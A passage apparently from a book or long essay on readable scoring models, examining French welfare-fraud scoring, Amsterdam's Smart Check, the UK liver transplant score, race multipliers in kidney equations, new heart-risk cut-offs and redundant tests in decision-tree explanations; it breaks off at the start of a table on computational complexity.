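The data behind the 2.9 are a more serious problem. The random files cover October 2021 to March 2023, before prefilled forms existed, so nobody in them had corrected one. The statisticians had to compare what people declared on blank forms with the income data that the agency now uses for prefilling. Among claimants who declared over 150 euros too little, 48% had overpayments in the target range, compared with 16% of everyone else. But someone who forgets a payslip on a blank form may differ from someone who sees a figure, believes it is wrong and changes it. The 2.9 is visible in the code, but only inspections of people who corrected prefilled forms can show whether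 it is right for them.

### A cut-off that depends on staff

Neither model contains a decision cut-off. Each month the agency scores every household and gives inspectors a list of files in descending order of score. The effective cut-off is the point where inspectors stop working through the list, though they also use other information and plan their routes to save travel. They must leave a minimum interval between inspections of the same household, which rose to 24 months in March 2026.

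That point can change while the model stays the same. Cnaf used its 2018 model in both 2021 and 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net's brief, high scores led to 254,158 inspections in 2021, equal to 1.9% of claimant households. Cnaf gives 166,000 for 2024, or 1.2%. A household whose score placed it 1.5% from the top would have had good reason to expect an inspection in 2021 and much less in 2024, but it could not have learned this from the code.

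The position of the cut-off also determines who gets inspected. The working group concentrated on single parents, who are not a category in the model. Most of the figures below come from the minutes. The first, single parents' share of claimants, is calculated from three of the others. Overpayments in the target range occur in 31% of single-parent households and 18% of all households, and single-parent households account for 27% of such overpayments, so they make up about 0.27 × 18 / 31 = 16% of claimants.

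| Group of households | Share who are single parents |
|---|---|
| All claimants | about 16% |
| Households with a large, long overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, model 2 | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, 2018 model and model 1 | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, 2018 model | 49% |

Most inspected files have scores in the top 5%, and inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1%. The agency expects to do many more of these inspections because prefilled forms free up staff. The minutes present this as a way to make the effects less concentrated, because single parents would be about 50% of households inspected at the top 1% but only 40 to 43% at the top 5%. But the top 5% contains five times as many households, so the number of single-parent households inspected would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000, or from roughly 3% of all such households to 13%.

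A high share at the top doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Single parents more often have overpayments in the target range, and the ranking puts people with several risk factors, like the invented mother, near the top. Testing whether the model exaggerates single parents' risk would require comparing how often inspectors find overpayments among them and among other claimants with the same score. The agency plans to monitor each group's share of actual inspections, how many high-scoring files go unchecked, and how often inspections find an overpayment. Its list of indicators doesn't break that last rate down by group.

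### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organizations took the agency to the Conseil d'État in October 2024, and ten more have since joined. They want the court to overturn the agency's refusal to stop using the score. The plaintiffs, who include ANAS, an association of social workers, mainly argue that scoring everyone is disproportionate to the aim of reducing overpayments. Their other arguments depend on the model's numbers to varying degrees.

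The plaintiffs base their claim of direct discrimination on the model's coefficients. French law forbids treating people worse because of characteristics that include their family situation and economic vulnerability, and the plaintiffs argue that the model does this whenever a protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1. Their examples include having an inactive partner, having an older child and receiving minimum income. The agency replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs answer that using someone's family situation to calculate a benefit does them no harm, but using it to select them for inspection does.

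Their test is technically weak because whether a ratio exceeds 1 depends on which group the statisticians chose as the baseline. For the input on adults' work, 98% of single parents belong to the baseline group, whose ratio is 1 by definition. The working group concluded that the input adds no risk for them. But couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8, so single parents have 1.25 times the odds of those couples from this input alone. If working couples were the baseline, the published table would show 1.25 for single parents, the constant would change to compensate, and every score would stay the same. A legal test based on odds ratios would have to compare the groups' ratios with each other rather than with 1.

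The plaintiffs based their claim of indirect discrimination on an internal study from October 2025, not on the model's coefficients. In the study, the agency's statisticians ran the old and new models on claimants and compared the top 5% of scores with the whole population. The plaintiffs report that single mothers, families with children, unemployed people and households with a member from outside the European Union were over-represented in the new model's top scores. Sex and nationality are not inputs. The plaintiffs submitted the study in December, a month before the agency published the code, and they still had not seen the code of the 2018 version, which was in use when the dispute began.

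According to the plaintiffs, Cnaf argued in court that its own study was not reliable or significant. Its better argument is that the law allows unequal effects if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The benefits most prone to error are means-tested, so any useful score will select poorer households more often. Cnaf adds that its model selects people with no income less often than a random draw would, because they have fewer earnings to misreport. The strength of this defense depends on how many more overpayments the score finds than simpler methods do. The agency plans to compare the score with a random draw and with selecting the households that receive the most money.

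Another argument depends on the effective cut-off for inspection. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that calculating a score can count as such a decision if it significantly affects the person. The plaintiffs quote the statement in the minutes that inspectors check almost all of the top 1% of files. The minutes also report that 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more under the 2018 model went unchecked for a year, which favors the agency. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless many files above 0.9 were outside the top 1%, or recent inspections had made them temporarily exempt. Both describe what inspectors did with the list, which can't be determined by reading the code.

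Cnaf's press kit *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) stresses that an inspector makes the decision and that the score leads to fewer than 1% of all checks. The percentage is accurate but misleading, because most checks are automatic data comparisons with an average financial effect of 16 euros. The average effect of an on-site inspection is 5,730 euros, and the score led to 46% of those inspections in 2024.

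La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted a model to decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. It built an additive model with 15 inputs about things like housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists audited the model. They had its code, and the city ran their tests on confidential data and gave them the totals.

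The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The audit gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
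| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst, at almost twice the rate of Western applicants, even though nationality was not an input.

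To correct this, the city reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants who had not deserved one. On the test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

The correction made other comparisons worse. In the table, the share of applicants wrongly flagged (second row) equals the share flagged (first row) multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong (fourth row). For non-Dutch applicants, this is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. If the city had lowered that 17.7% to 13.7% without changing either group's flagging rate, only 26% of non-Dutch flags would have been wrong, against 40% of Dutch ones. In practice the flagging rates changed too, but the gap in the share of wrong flags still grew considerably. The gap between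 full-time parents and other applicants in the share of blameless people whom the model flagged also grew considerably.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, and the share that found a problem was almost the same as under the old procedure. The city abandoned the model that November. Its entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the city's earlier claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and judges applications better.

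### Why a higher cut-off would not have been enough

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off was too low, because the model wrongly flagged far more people in the pilot than one would expect from the number of cases it missed. Lighthouse traced this to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

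A short calculation shows how much this matters. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27 in a population where half the cases are positive. If only 7% are positive and the groups are otherwise alike, we have to multiply by the ratio of the two populations' odds:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07/0.93}{0.50/0.50} \approx 0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 equal a probability of about 9%. The cut-off of 0.56 would therefore have sent people to an investigator at that low a probability, although it looks like "more likely than not". To require a true probability of 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. These estimates are rough because past investigations were not a random sample and caseworkers may have flagged the wrong 7%. But anyone who knew the two percentages could have calculated these estimates before the pilot, without any new outcomes. The model's curves and cut-off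 would not have been enough, because the 7% describes Amsterdam's applicants and can't be read from the model.

Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. Its effect on the gap between groups depends on how the scores of blameless applicants are distributed in each. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and the numbers of people wrongly flagged are as follows:

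| Cut-off | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 102 | 78 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 30 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

In this invented case, a higher cut-off spares most people in both groups, but the remaining errors fall even more heavily on Dutch applicants. With other distributions, the ratio of errors between the groups would shrink. Moving a single cut-off doesn't change the ranking, and the reversed bias was in the ranking. The city could have set a separate cut-off for each nationality, but that would have meant deliberately treating people differently by nationality.

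Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The pilot lasted only about three months, so chance may account for part of it, and the applicants may have differed from those of two years earlier. Because the model is readable, someone could plot the curves for its 15 inputs before and after the reweighting and see which moved most. Those inputs are the most likely stand-ins for nationality. This would help narrow down the source of the bias, but detecting the bias first required investigators' verdicts on individual applications, because the curves don't show which of the flagged people had done nothing wrong.

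## Medical scores: time horizons, multipliers and treatment cut-offs

The journalists who audited Amsterdam's model depended on the city to run their tests. Outsiders can check medical formulas more easily, because doctors publish them and many research groups have patient records to test them on. If people can find and correct harmful numbers by reading, they should be able to do it in medicine. Three formulas make good test cases: a score that ranks people for liver transplants, an equation that estimates kidney function, and a set of equations that estimates the risk of heart disease.

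### Five years with a new liver and five years without

NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that allocates donated organs in the UK, counted 781 people on its liver transplant list in March 2025. Until 2018 it offered livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital picked the patient. It now offers most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country, in order of their Transplant Benefit Score, but hospitals still pick the patient when a liver comes from a donor whose heart has stopped. No score guarantees a liver, because the supply of donors sets the effective cut-off, much as staffing sets it for French welfare inspections.

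NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as a patient's expected survival over five years with the donor's liver, minus expected survival over five years on the waiting list:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 \big[S_T(t) - S_W(t)\big]\,dt$$

Here S_T(t) is the chance of being alive t years after a transplant, and S_W(t) is the chance of being alive after waiting t years without one. Both are between 0 and 1, so nobody can gain more than five years.

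Suppose a 30-year-old patient would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. The table shows how many extra years the score would count for each patient under different time horizons.

| Horizon | Patient of 30 | Patient of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 |
| 10 years | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 0.7 = 9.3 |
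| 15 years | 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 | 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 |
| None | 35 − 2.5 = 32.5 | 12 − 0.7 = 11.3 |

With a five-year horizon, the older patient comes first, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years of life. The younger patient moves ahead only if the horizon is longer than 13.8 years.

The horizon leaves out everything the younger patient gains after the fifth year, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die while waiting. The horizon doesn't favor older people by itself. If both patients had only 0.7 years left without a transplant, both would score 4.3. Readers can work this out from the definition, but to learn whether the score actually puts older patients first, they also need the fitted coefficients and data on some patients.

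### What the score does with age

In 2024, researchers calculated the score using records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. The unit had seen 2,093 people with chronic liver disease since 2002, and 1,808 of them had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' blood results and ages with representative synthetic data, then compared two age groups. UKELD is a British index of liver disease severity.

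| Median | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The two groups were equally ill, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. The highest possible score is five years, or 1,826 days, and both groups' predicted survival with a transplant was close to that. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups.

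Some patients aged 60 or over could reach a score that made an offer likely even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and continental European schemes used for comparison did not favor either age group. The researchers caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions of benefit inaccurate.

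Someone reading the coefficients could easily have got the effect of age backwards. In the original model for patients without cancer, the hazard ratio for age is 0.85, which, taken alone, would mean that older patients are less likely to die while waiting. But the model also has terms for interactions between inputs, and NHS Blood and Transplant warns against interpreting the main coefficient of any input that appears in one.

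### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The agency argues that the scheme has done what it was meant to do. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared the scheme's first two years with the period before it. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, people lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. The researchers who studied the effect of age acknowledge that the scheme also evened out death rates between age groups. On this view, it is right to give a high score to someone who would probably die within nine months.

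NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, has figures covering a longer period for adults on the ordinary list, which excludes the most urgent cases.

| Year of joining the list | Transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% |
| 2018/19 (first year of the scheme) | 74% | 6% |
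| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% |

The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, and the share of people who get one within a year has not recovered. Even so, fewer people die or become too ill for a transplant than before the scheme. The difference between 2023/24 and the three earlier years is 2.8 percentage points, or about 26 people a year. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

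A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this improvement came from the score. It also can't justify the five-year horizon, since it counts a death at 35 the same as a death at 68.

### Fourteen versions of the same score

NHS Blood and Transplant had developed the models in 2014 using data on people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. It planned to update the numbers regularly. After the launch, its monitoring committee became concerned that people with liver cancer were getting few offers. In November 2019 the agency set up a working group to re-estimate the models using records up to 2016.

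Estimating how long people live without a transplant was the hardest part. Doctors had usually given livers to the sickest patients, who left the waiting-list data when their risk of death was highest. The original model compensated by giving more weight to similar patients who were still waiting. But few people wait longer than two years, so there was little evidence for the last three years of the five-year estimate. The group eventually replaced the underlying survival curves with ones based on published death rates.

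The agency can now follow transplant patients for much longer than five years, but hardly anyone spends ten years on the list. With a longer horizon, estimates of survival without a transplant would therefore depend even more on assumptions.

In a results paper with the same title as the methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant tested fourteen versions of the score on 559 donors and 1,194 people listed in 2018/19. One input was the year a person joined the list. Because the data ended in 2012, the agency had been treating every new patient as if they had joined in the earliest year, which was 2006, or 2009 for those with cancer. Two versions used the same updated data and differed only in this choice of year.

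| Version | Deaths and removals for worsening illness | Donors for whom a cancer patient ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest year | 51 | 3% |
| Latest year, 2016 | 45 | 21% |
| Version that the group recommended | 48 | 15% |

Changing the assumed year increased the number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 15 to 116. Across all fourteen versions, however, deaths and removals ranged only from 42 to 52. The actual number was 61, but the simulations assume that hospitals accept every offer, which they don't in practice. This is another example of Dawes's flat maximum, since very different rankings of patients led to similar totals. The totals were therefore of little use to the group in choosing a version. It rejected several because cancer patients, who made up 21% of the list, ranked first too rarely or too often.

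The paper also reported how the recommended version would affect different age groups. Compared with actual transplants that year, the share of listed patients in their sixties who got a liver would have risen from 55% to 63%. It would have fallen from 51% to 39% for patients aged 17 to 29, and from 38% to 31% for those in their forties. The agency attributed the shift to cancer patients, who tend to be older and would get more livers. The group accepted it as a consequence of treating cancer patients more fairly.

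The agency updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set to zero one of the new coefficients, the one for being in hospital while waiting. By then it had known for eighteen months that a re-estimated score would favor older patients, but the researchers' study of age appeared only a year later.

### Seven years to a review

The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. In its *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organizations argue that the five-year horizon underestimates how much younger people benefit from a transplant. They ask the agency to give more weight to later years and to include quality of life in the score. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa.

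The organizations complain that the weight of each input in the score is unclear, even though the agency has published papers with many hazard ratios. PSC Support notes that researchers had already written to *The Lancet* in March 2023 about implausible results from the score. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to an official review in March 2025, seven years after the launch.

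According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft review that September, the reviewers recommended that a new scheme not use age as an unadjusted input. They also recommended an appeals process and a calculator that people could use to work out scores. The charity was alarmed to learn that the agency had left some agreed changes unimplemented for over five years. In December 2025, the agency's medical director for transplantation announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and implementation would begin.

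### The race multiplier in kidney equations

Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start collecting waiting time for a transplant once the estimate is 20 or below. The standard equation from 2009, known as CKD-EPI, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A refitted version replaced it in 2021. For a man whose creatinine, c, is above 0.9 mg/dL, the two equations are:

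```
2009:  141 × (c / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age  × 1.159 if Black
2021:  142 × (c / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age
```

The 2009 equation gives a 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 an estimate of 18.0 if he is not Black, so he can start collecting waiting time. A Black man with the same age and creatinine gets 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, which is above the cut-off of 20. His estimate without the multiplier would have to fall to 20 / 1.159 = 17.3 before he qualified. If both men lost two units of kidney function a year, the Black man would qualify 16 months later than the other. The 2021 equation gives both men 19.3.

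The multiplier was based on the studies behind the equation, in which Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than others of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. An earlier equation, in use since about 2000, had a larger multiplier of 1.21. Laboratories often printed two results side by side, one for African Americans and one for everyone else, so doctors could see the effect without calculating it.

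But the limit of 20 was in the transplant rules, not in the equation or on the laboratory report. To see how many people the multiplier kept off the list, someone had to apply the multiplier and the limit together to patients. Salman Ahmed and colleagues did this for a Boston hospital network in a 2021 article in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Without the multiplier, 64 more Black patients would have had an estimate of 20 or below, and doctors had not referred any of them for a transplant.

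By then, students and doctors had been campaigning against the multiplier for several years, and some hospitals had dropped it. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the available equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error of each equation, and a plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

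| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

Deleting the multiplier would have left a large error for Black patients and changed nothing for anyone else. Refitting the other numbers roughly halved that error but introduced an error for everyone else. The same paper found that adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gave more accurate estimates without race. A task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended the new equations in September 2021.

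The American transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022. In January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that over 14,300 people had been credited with an average of two years of waiting time. The correction did not help patients who had already died on the list or people whom no doctor had ever put on it.

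### New risk equations, old cut-offs

American doctors decide whether to recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, partly from a person's estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Since 2013 they had estimated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, using 7.5% as the main cut-off. In November 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, developed and tested on data from more than six million adults. It leaves out race and includes kidney function. PREVENT usually gives lower figures because the old equations, based on studies that began decades earlier, overestimated the risk for many people today.

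Two teams soon calculated what would happen if doctors changed the equations but kept the cut-offs. Both used a nationally representative US health survey. Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found that the average estimated risk for adults aged 40 to 75 fell from 8.0% to 4.3%, and the number of people who met the criteria for statins from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

Diao and colleagues (2024), in *JAMA*, used a wider age range and counted people who already took the drugs as well as those who qualified for them. They projected that the number of people taking or qualifying for statins would fall by 14.3 million, and the number for blood pressure drugs by 2.6 million. They estimated that this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

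These projections don't mean that PREVENT is wrong. Roughly 134 to 158 people would have to stay eligible for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke. That figure is the number of people who would lose eligibility divided by the number of extra heart attacks and strokes, and it varies with how much the two groups overlap. Whether this is worthwhile depends on side effects, costs and what patients want, so guideline writers have to reconsider it even when the new risk estimate is more accurate.

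They changed the cut-offs. The 2025 guideline on high blood pressure, from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, covers people whose blood pressure is only moderately raised. It recommends drugs for those with a PREVENT risk of at least 7.5%, where the previous guideline had used 10% with the old equations. This 7.5% includes the risk of heart failure, so it is not comparable with the old statin cut-off of 7.5%. The 2026 cholesterol guideline uses PREVENT's estimate for heart attacks and strokes alone, with new risk categories:

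| Category | Pooled Cohort Equations, 2018 guideline | PREVENT, 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 5% | below 3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more |

The average estimate fell from 8.0% to 4.3%. If every estimate fell by the same proportion, the old boundaries of 5%, 7.5% and 20% would become 2.7%, 4.0% and 10.8%. Two of the new boundaries are close to these scaled figures, but the intermediate category starts at 5% rather than 4.0%. A person whose old estimate was 8.5% would have a new one of about 4.6% and move from intermediate to borderline. Real estimates don't all fall by the same proportion, so this is only a rough guide to who changes category.

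### Did publication help?

Defenders of readable models can point out that all three disputes depended on published formulas. The researchers who studied age could calculate liver scores for patients in Edinburgh without asking the agency to run its software. Publication also let hospitals repair some of the damage, because they could recalculate an estimate from a years-old creatinine result without the multiplier and work out when the patient should have joined the list. With a secret formula, they would have needed its owner's help for every patient.

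I think this is a strong argument for publishing formulas, but it doesn't explain the delays. Two teams measured the effect of PREVENT within nine months, before either guideline adopted it. Outside researchers took six years to measure the effect of age in the liver score, and race multipliers had been in use for about two decades before the official kidney equation changed. The kidney equation took the longest to change, even though it was the simplest of the three formulas and its multiplier was the easiest number to understand.

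The two teams had an old formula to compare with the new one, a representative sample of the public, and a decision that guideline writers had not yet made. The liver agency had much of this in 2021, including a table of transplants by age, but it was trying to solve a different problem. Survey data that would have shown how many people the kidney multiplier affected were available throughout, but many doctors regarded the multiplier as a correction and saw no reason to check.

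The calculator that the liver reviewers recommended would make it much easier for patients to check how age affects their score. A patient of 30 could, for example, enter the same blood results with an age of 65. Somebody would still have to run the score on the whole waiting list to find out how many livers go to each age group.

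## What automated checks can establish that reading cannot

Many participants in the user studies couldn't work out what a printed model would do, even for a single case. Supporters of readable models answer that a structure short enough to print is also easy for a computer to analyze. A computer can go through every possible case, including those no reader would think of. If that works, a readable structure is useful even when people read it badly.

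### When a path misstates the reason

A tree seems to explain its own decisions, because anyone can list the tests that a case went through on its way to a leaf. To judge such a list, researchers compare it with a *sufficient reason*, a smallest set of facts about the case that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. For a model f and a case x, the facts in a set S are sufficient if

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z$$

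The left side is the output for a case that keeps x's values for the inputs in S and takes any values for the others. "Smallest" usually means only that one can't drop an input from S, although a different set might have fewer inputs.

In the loan tree with thresholds of 1,800 and 30%, applicant 7 earns 3,000 and has a debt share of 40%. The applicant's path is "income at least 1,800, debt share above 30%, refuse". But the tree refuses everyone with a debt share of 40%, low earners at the income test and the rest at the debt test. The debt share alone is a sufficient reason, so the income test is redundant. A letter based on the path would list an adequate income among the grounds for refusal. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) reports the same flaw in a textbook's example tree, which tests whether y exceeds 0.73 and then whether x exceeds 0.64.

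A path can also leave out a reason for refusal. With thresholds of 2,600 and 30%, applicant 5 fails both tests, but the path stops at the first one, income. If the lender mentions only income, the applicant may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again.

In the loan tree, the income test on applicant 7's path is redundant for any pair of thresholds. In other trees it depends on the numbers. Suppose a lender sets a different debt limit for each income group:

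```
if monthly income < 2,000:   refuse if debt share > p
else:                        refuse if debt share > q
```

A reader who sees only a model's structure can't tell which paths contain a redundant test, because that depends on the thresholds. Suppose a model refuses loans to lower earners whose debt share is above p and to higher earners whose debt share is above q. If p is 30% and q is 45%, income is redundant on the path that refuses higher earners, because a debt share above 45% is over both limits. Income matters on the path that refuses lower earners, since someone with a debt share of 35% would get the loan with a higher income. Swapping p and q reverses this, and if they are equal, income never matters.

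### How common redundant tests are

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained trees on 67 public datasets with two standard programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of six.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a redundant test, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible cases that follow such a path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
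| Possible cases that follow such a path, worst tree | 89% | 98% |

The last two rows count combinations of input values, not people, so the share of real cases on these paths could be higher or lower.

They also examined 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one had at least one path with a redundant test. Making trees as small as possible does not solve the problem. One tree for the COMPAS data, from a paper that Rudin co-wrote on optimal trees, has only five paths, and three of them contain a redundant test. Deep trees can have many redundant tests. One path in a tree for thyroid disease has 40 tests, but five or six inputs are enough to determine the prediction.

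Izza and colleagues proved that a path in a decision tree can contain any number of redundant tests. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of m warning signs. Any tree that applies this rule must test for all m signs before approving an applicant who has none. If an applicant has only the sign that is tested last, the path to refusal also has m tests, even though that one sign is a sufficient reason to refuse. With 50 signs, 49 of the tests on that path are redundant. Reordering the tests wouldn't help, because some sign would still be tested last.

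A computer can remove the redundancy quickly. It goes through the inputs on a path one at a time and checks whether letting each take any value would make a path to a different prediction possible. If so, the input stays in the explanation. If not, the computer drops it permanently. For one path, this takes time at most proportional to the number of inputs multiplied by the size of the tree. The Interpretable AI trees took 70 seconds to train on average, and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree.

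*From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) applies the procedure to a published tree that diagnoses the most severe form of meningitis. One path to "yes" describes a patient who is over five, has no petechiae (pinpoint spots under the skin) or stiff neck, is vomiting, and has the value 0 for an input called "zone".

1. If age could vary, a younger patient without petechiae would get "no", so age stays.
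2. If petechiae could vary, no path to "no" would open up, so this input goes. The same is true of the stiff neck and the vomiting.
3. If the zone could vary, a patient in zone 1 would get "no", so the zone stays.

The tree therefore diagnoses the disease in every patient over five in zone 0. As Izza and colleagues point out in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)* (2023), it requires no symptoms to do so. A doctor who read the path would see vomiting on it and could easily assume that vomiting affected the diagnosis. The computer found the rule, but a person needs some knowledge of meningitis to recognize it as a mistake.

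### Must readable models be explained?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees are not explanations of themselves. *No silver bullet* (2023) extends the argument to decision lists, which are rules that a computer tries in order, and concludes in its subtitle that "interpretable ML models must be explained".

The argument assumes that a good explanation contains nothing unnecessary. Rudin could reply that the path is faithful, since the computer did make those tests in that order. That is true, and it is enough for a programmer tracing how the computer produced the output. But Applicant 7 wants to know what the refusal depended on, and the path wrongly includes income as a factor.

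But the critics' own results are also good evidence for readable models. *No silver bullet* acknowledges that exact explanations of these models can be computed quickly. In practice, this is true even of decision lists, for which finding a sufficient reason is hard in theory. A program can compute the explanation for the person who needs it.

Huang and Marques-Silva considered settings where running even a fast program for each decision is impractical. One can't simply delete the redundant tests, because what remains is usually no longer a tree. They convert the tree into a set of unordered rules, each of which is its own sufficient reason. For the loan tree, the rules would be:

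```
income < 1,800:                            refuse
debt share > 30%:                          refuse
income ≥ 1,800 and debt share ≤ 30%:       grant
```

At least one rule applies to every person, and when two apply, they never disagree. This form makes it obvious that high debts are enough for a refusal.

### Going through every total on a scorecard

A scorecard with yes-or-no items has a limited number of possible cases, so a computer can list them all. Take an invented card for loan applications:

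```
add 3 points for a late payment in the past year   (L)
add 2 points for another loan still outstanding     (O)
add 2 points for less than two years in the job     (J)
refuse if the total is at least 4
```

There are eight combinations of answers.

| Total | Combinations | Cut-off 3 | Cut-off 4 | Cut-off 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | grant | grant | grant |
| 2 | O; J | grant | grant | grant |
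| 3 | L | refuse | grant | grant |
| 4 | O and J | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 5 | L and O; L and J | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 7 | L, O and J | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 would change the decision only for people with another loan and a new job. Lowering it from 4 to 3 would change the decision only for people whose only problem is a late payment. Raising it from 6 to 7 would change nothing, because no combination adds up to 6.

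The list also shows the card's rule. At a cut-off of 4, the card refuses anyone with at least two of the three problems. A card with one point per item and a cut-off of 2 would make the same decisions, so the extra point for a late payment has no effect at this cut-off. At 5, a refusal requires a late payment, while at 3 a late payment alone is enough. Few readers would guess from the points that moving the cut-off by one changes the role of a late payment so much.

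With 20 items there are about a million combinations, which a computer can list in seconds. With 50 there are about a quadrillion, too many to list, but small whole-number points allow a shortcut. Instead of the combinations, the computer keeps a count of how many lead to each total, and updates it one item at a time:

```
start:      0 (1)
after L:    0 (1)   3 (1)
after O:    0 (1)   2 (1)   3 (1)   5 (1)
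after J:    0 (1)   2 (2)   3 (1)   4 (1)   5 (2)   7 (1)
```

If 50 items each have a whole number of points between −5 and 5, there are at most 251 different totals, so the table stays short. With coefficients such as 2.9137, nearly every combination could have its own total, and the table would save no work. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove a general version of this for additive models whose inputs take only a few values. Counting the cases that get a certain decision is hard in general but manageable when the coefficients have low precision, so rounding to whole points makes a model easier to check by computer as well as easier to read.

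### Which questions are hard to answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied how the computation needed to answer questions about a model grows with the model's size in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), which considered models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
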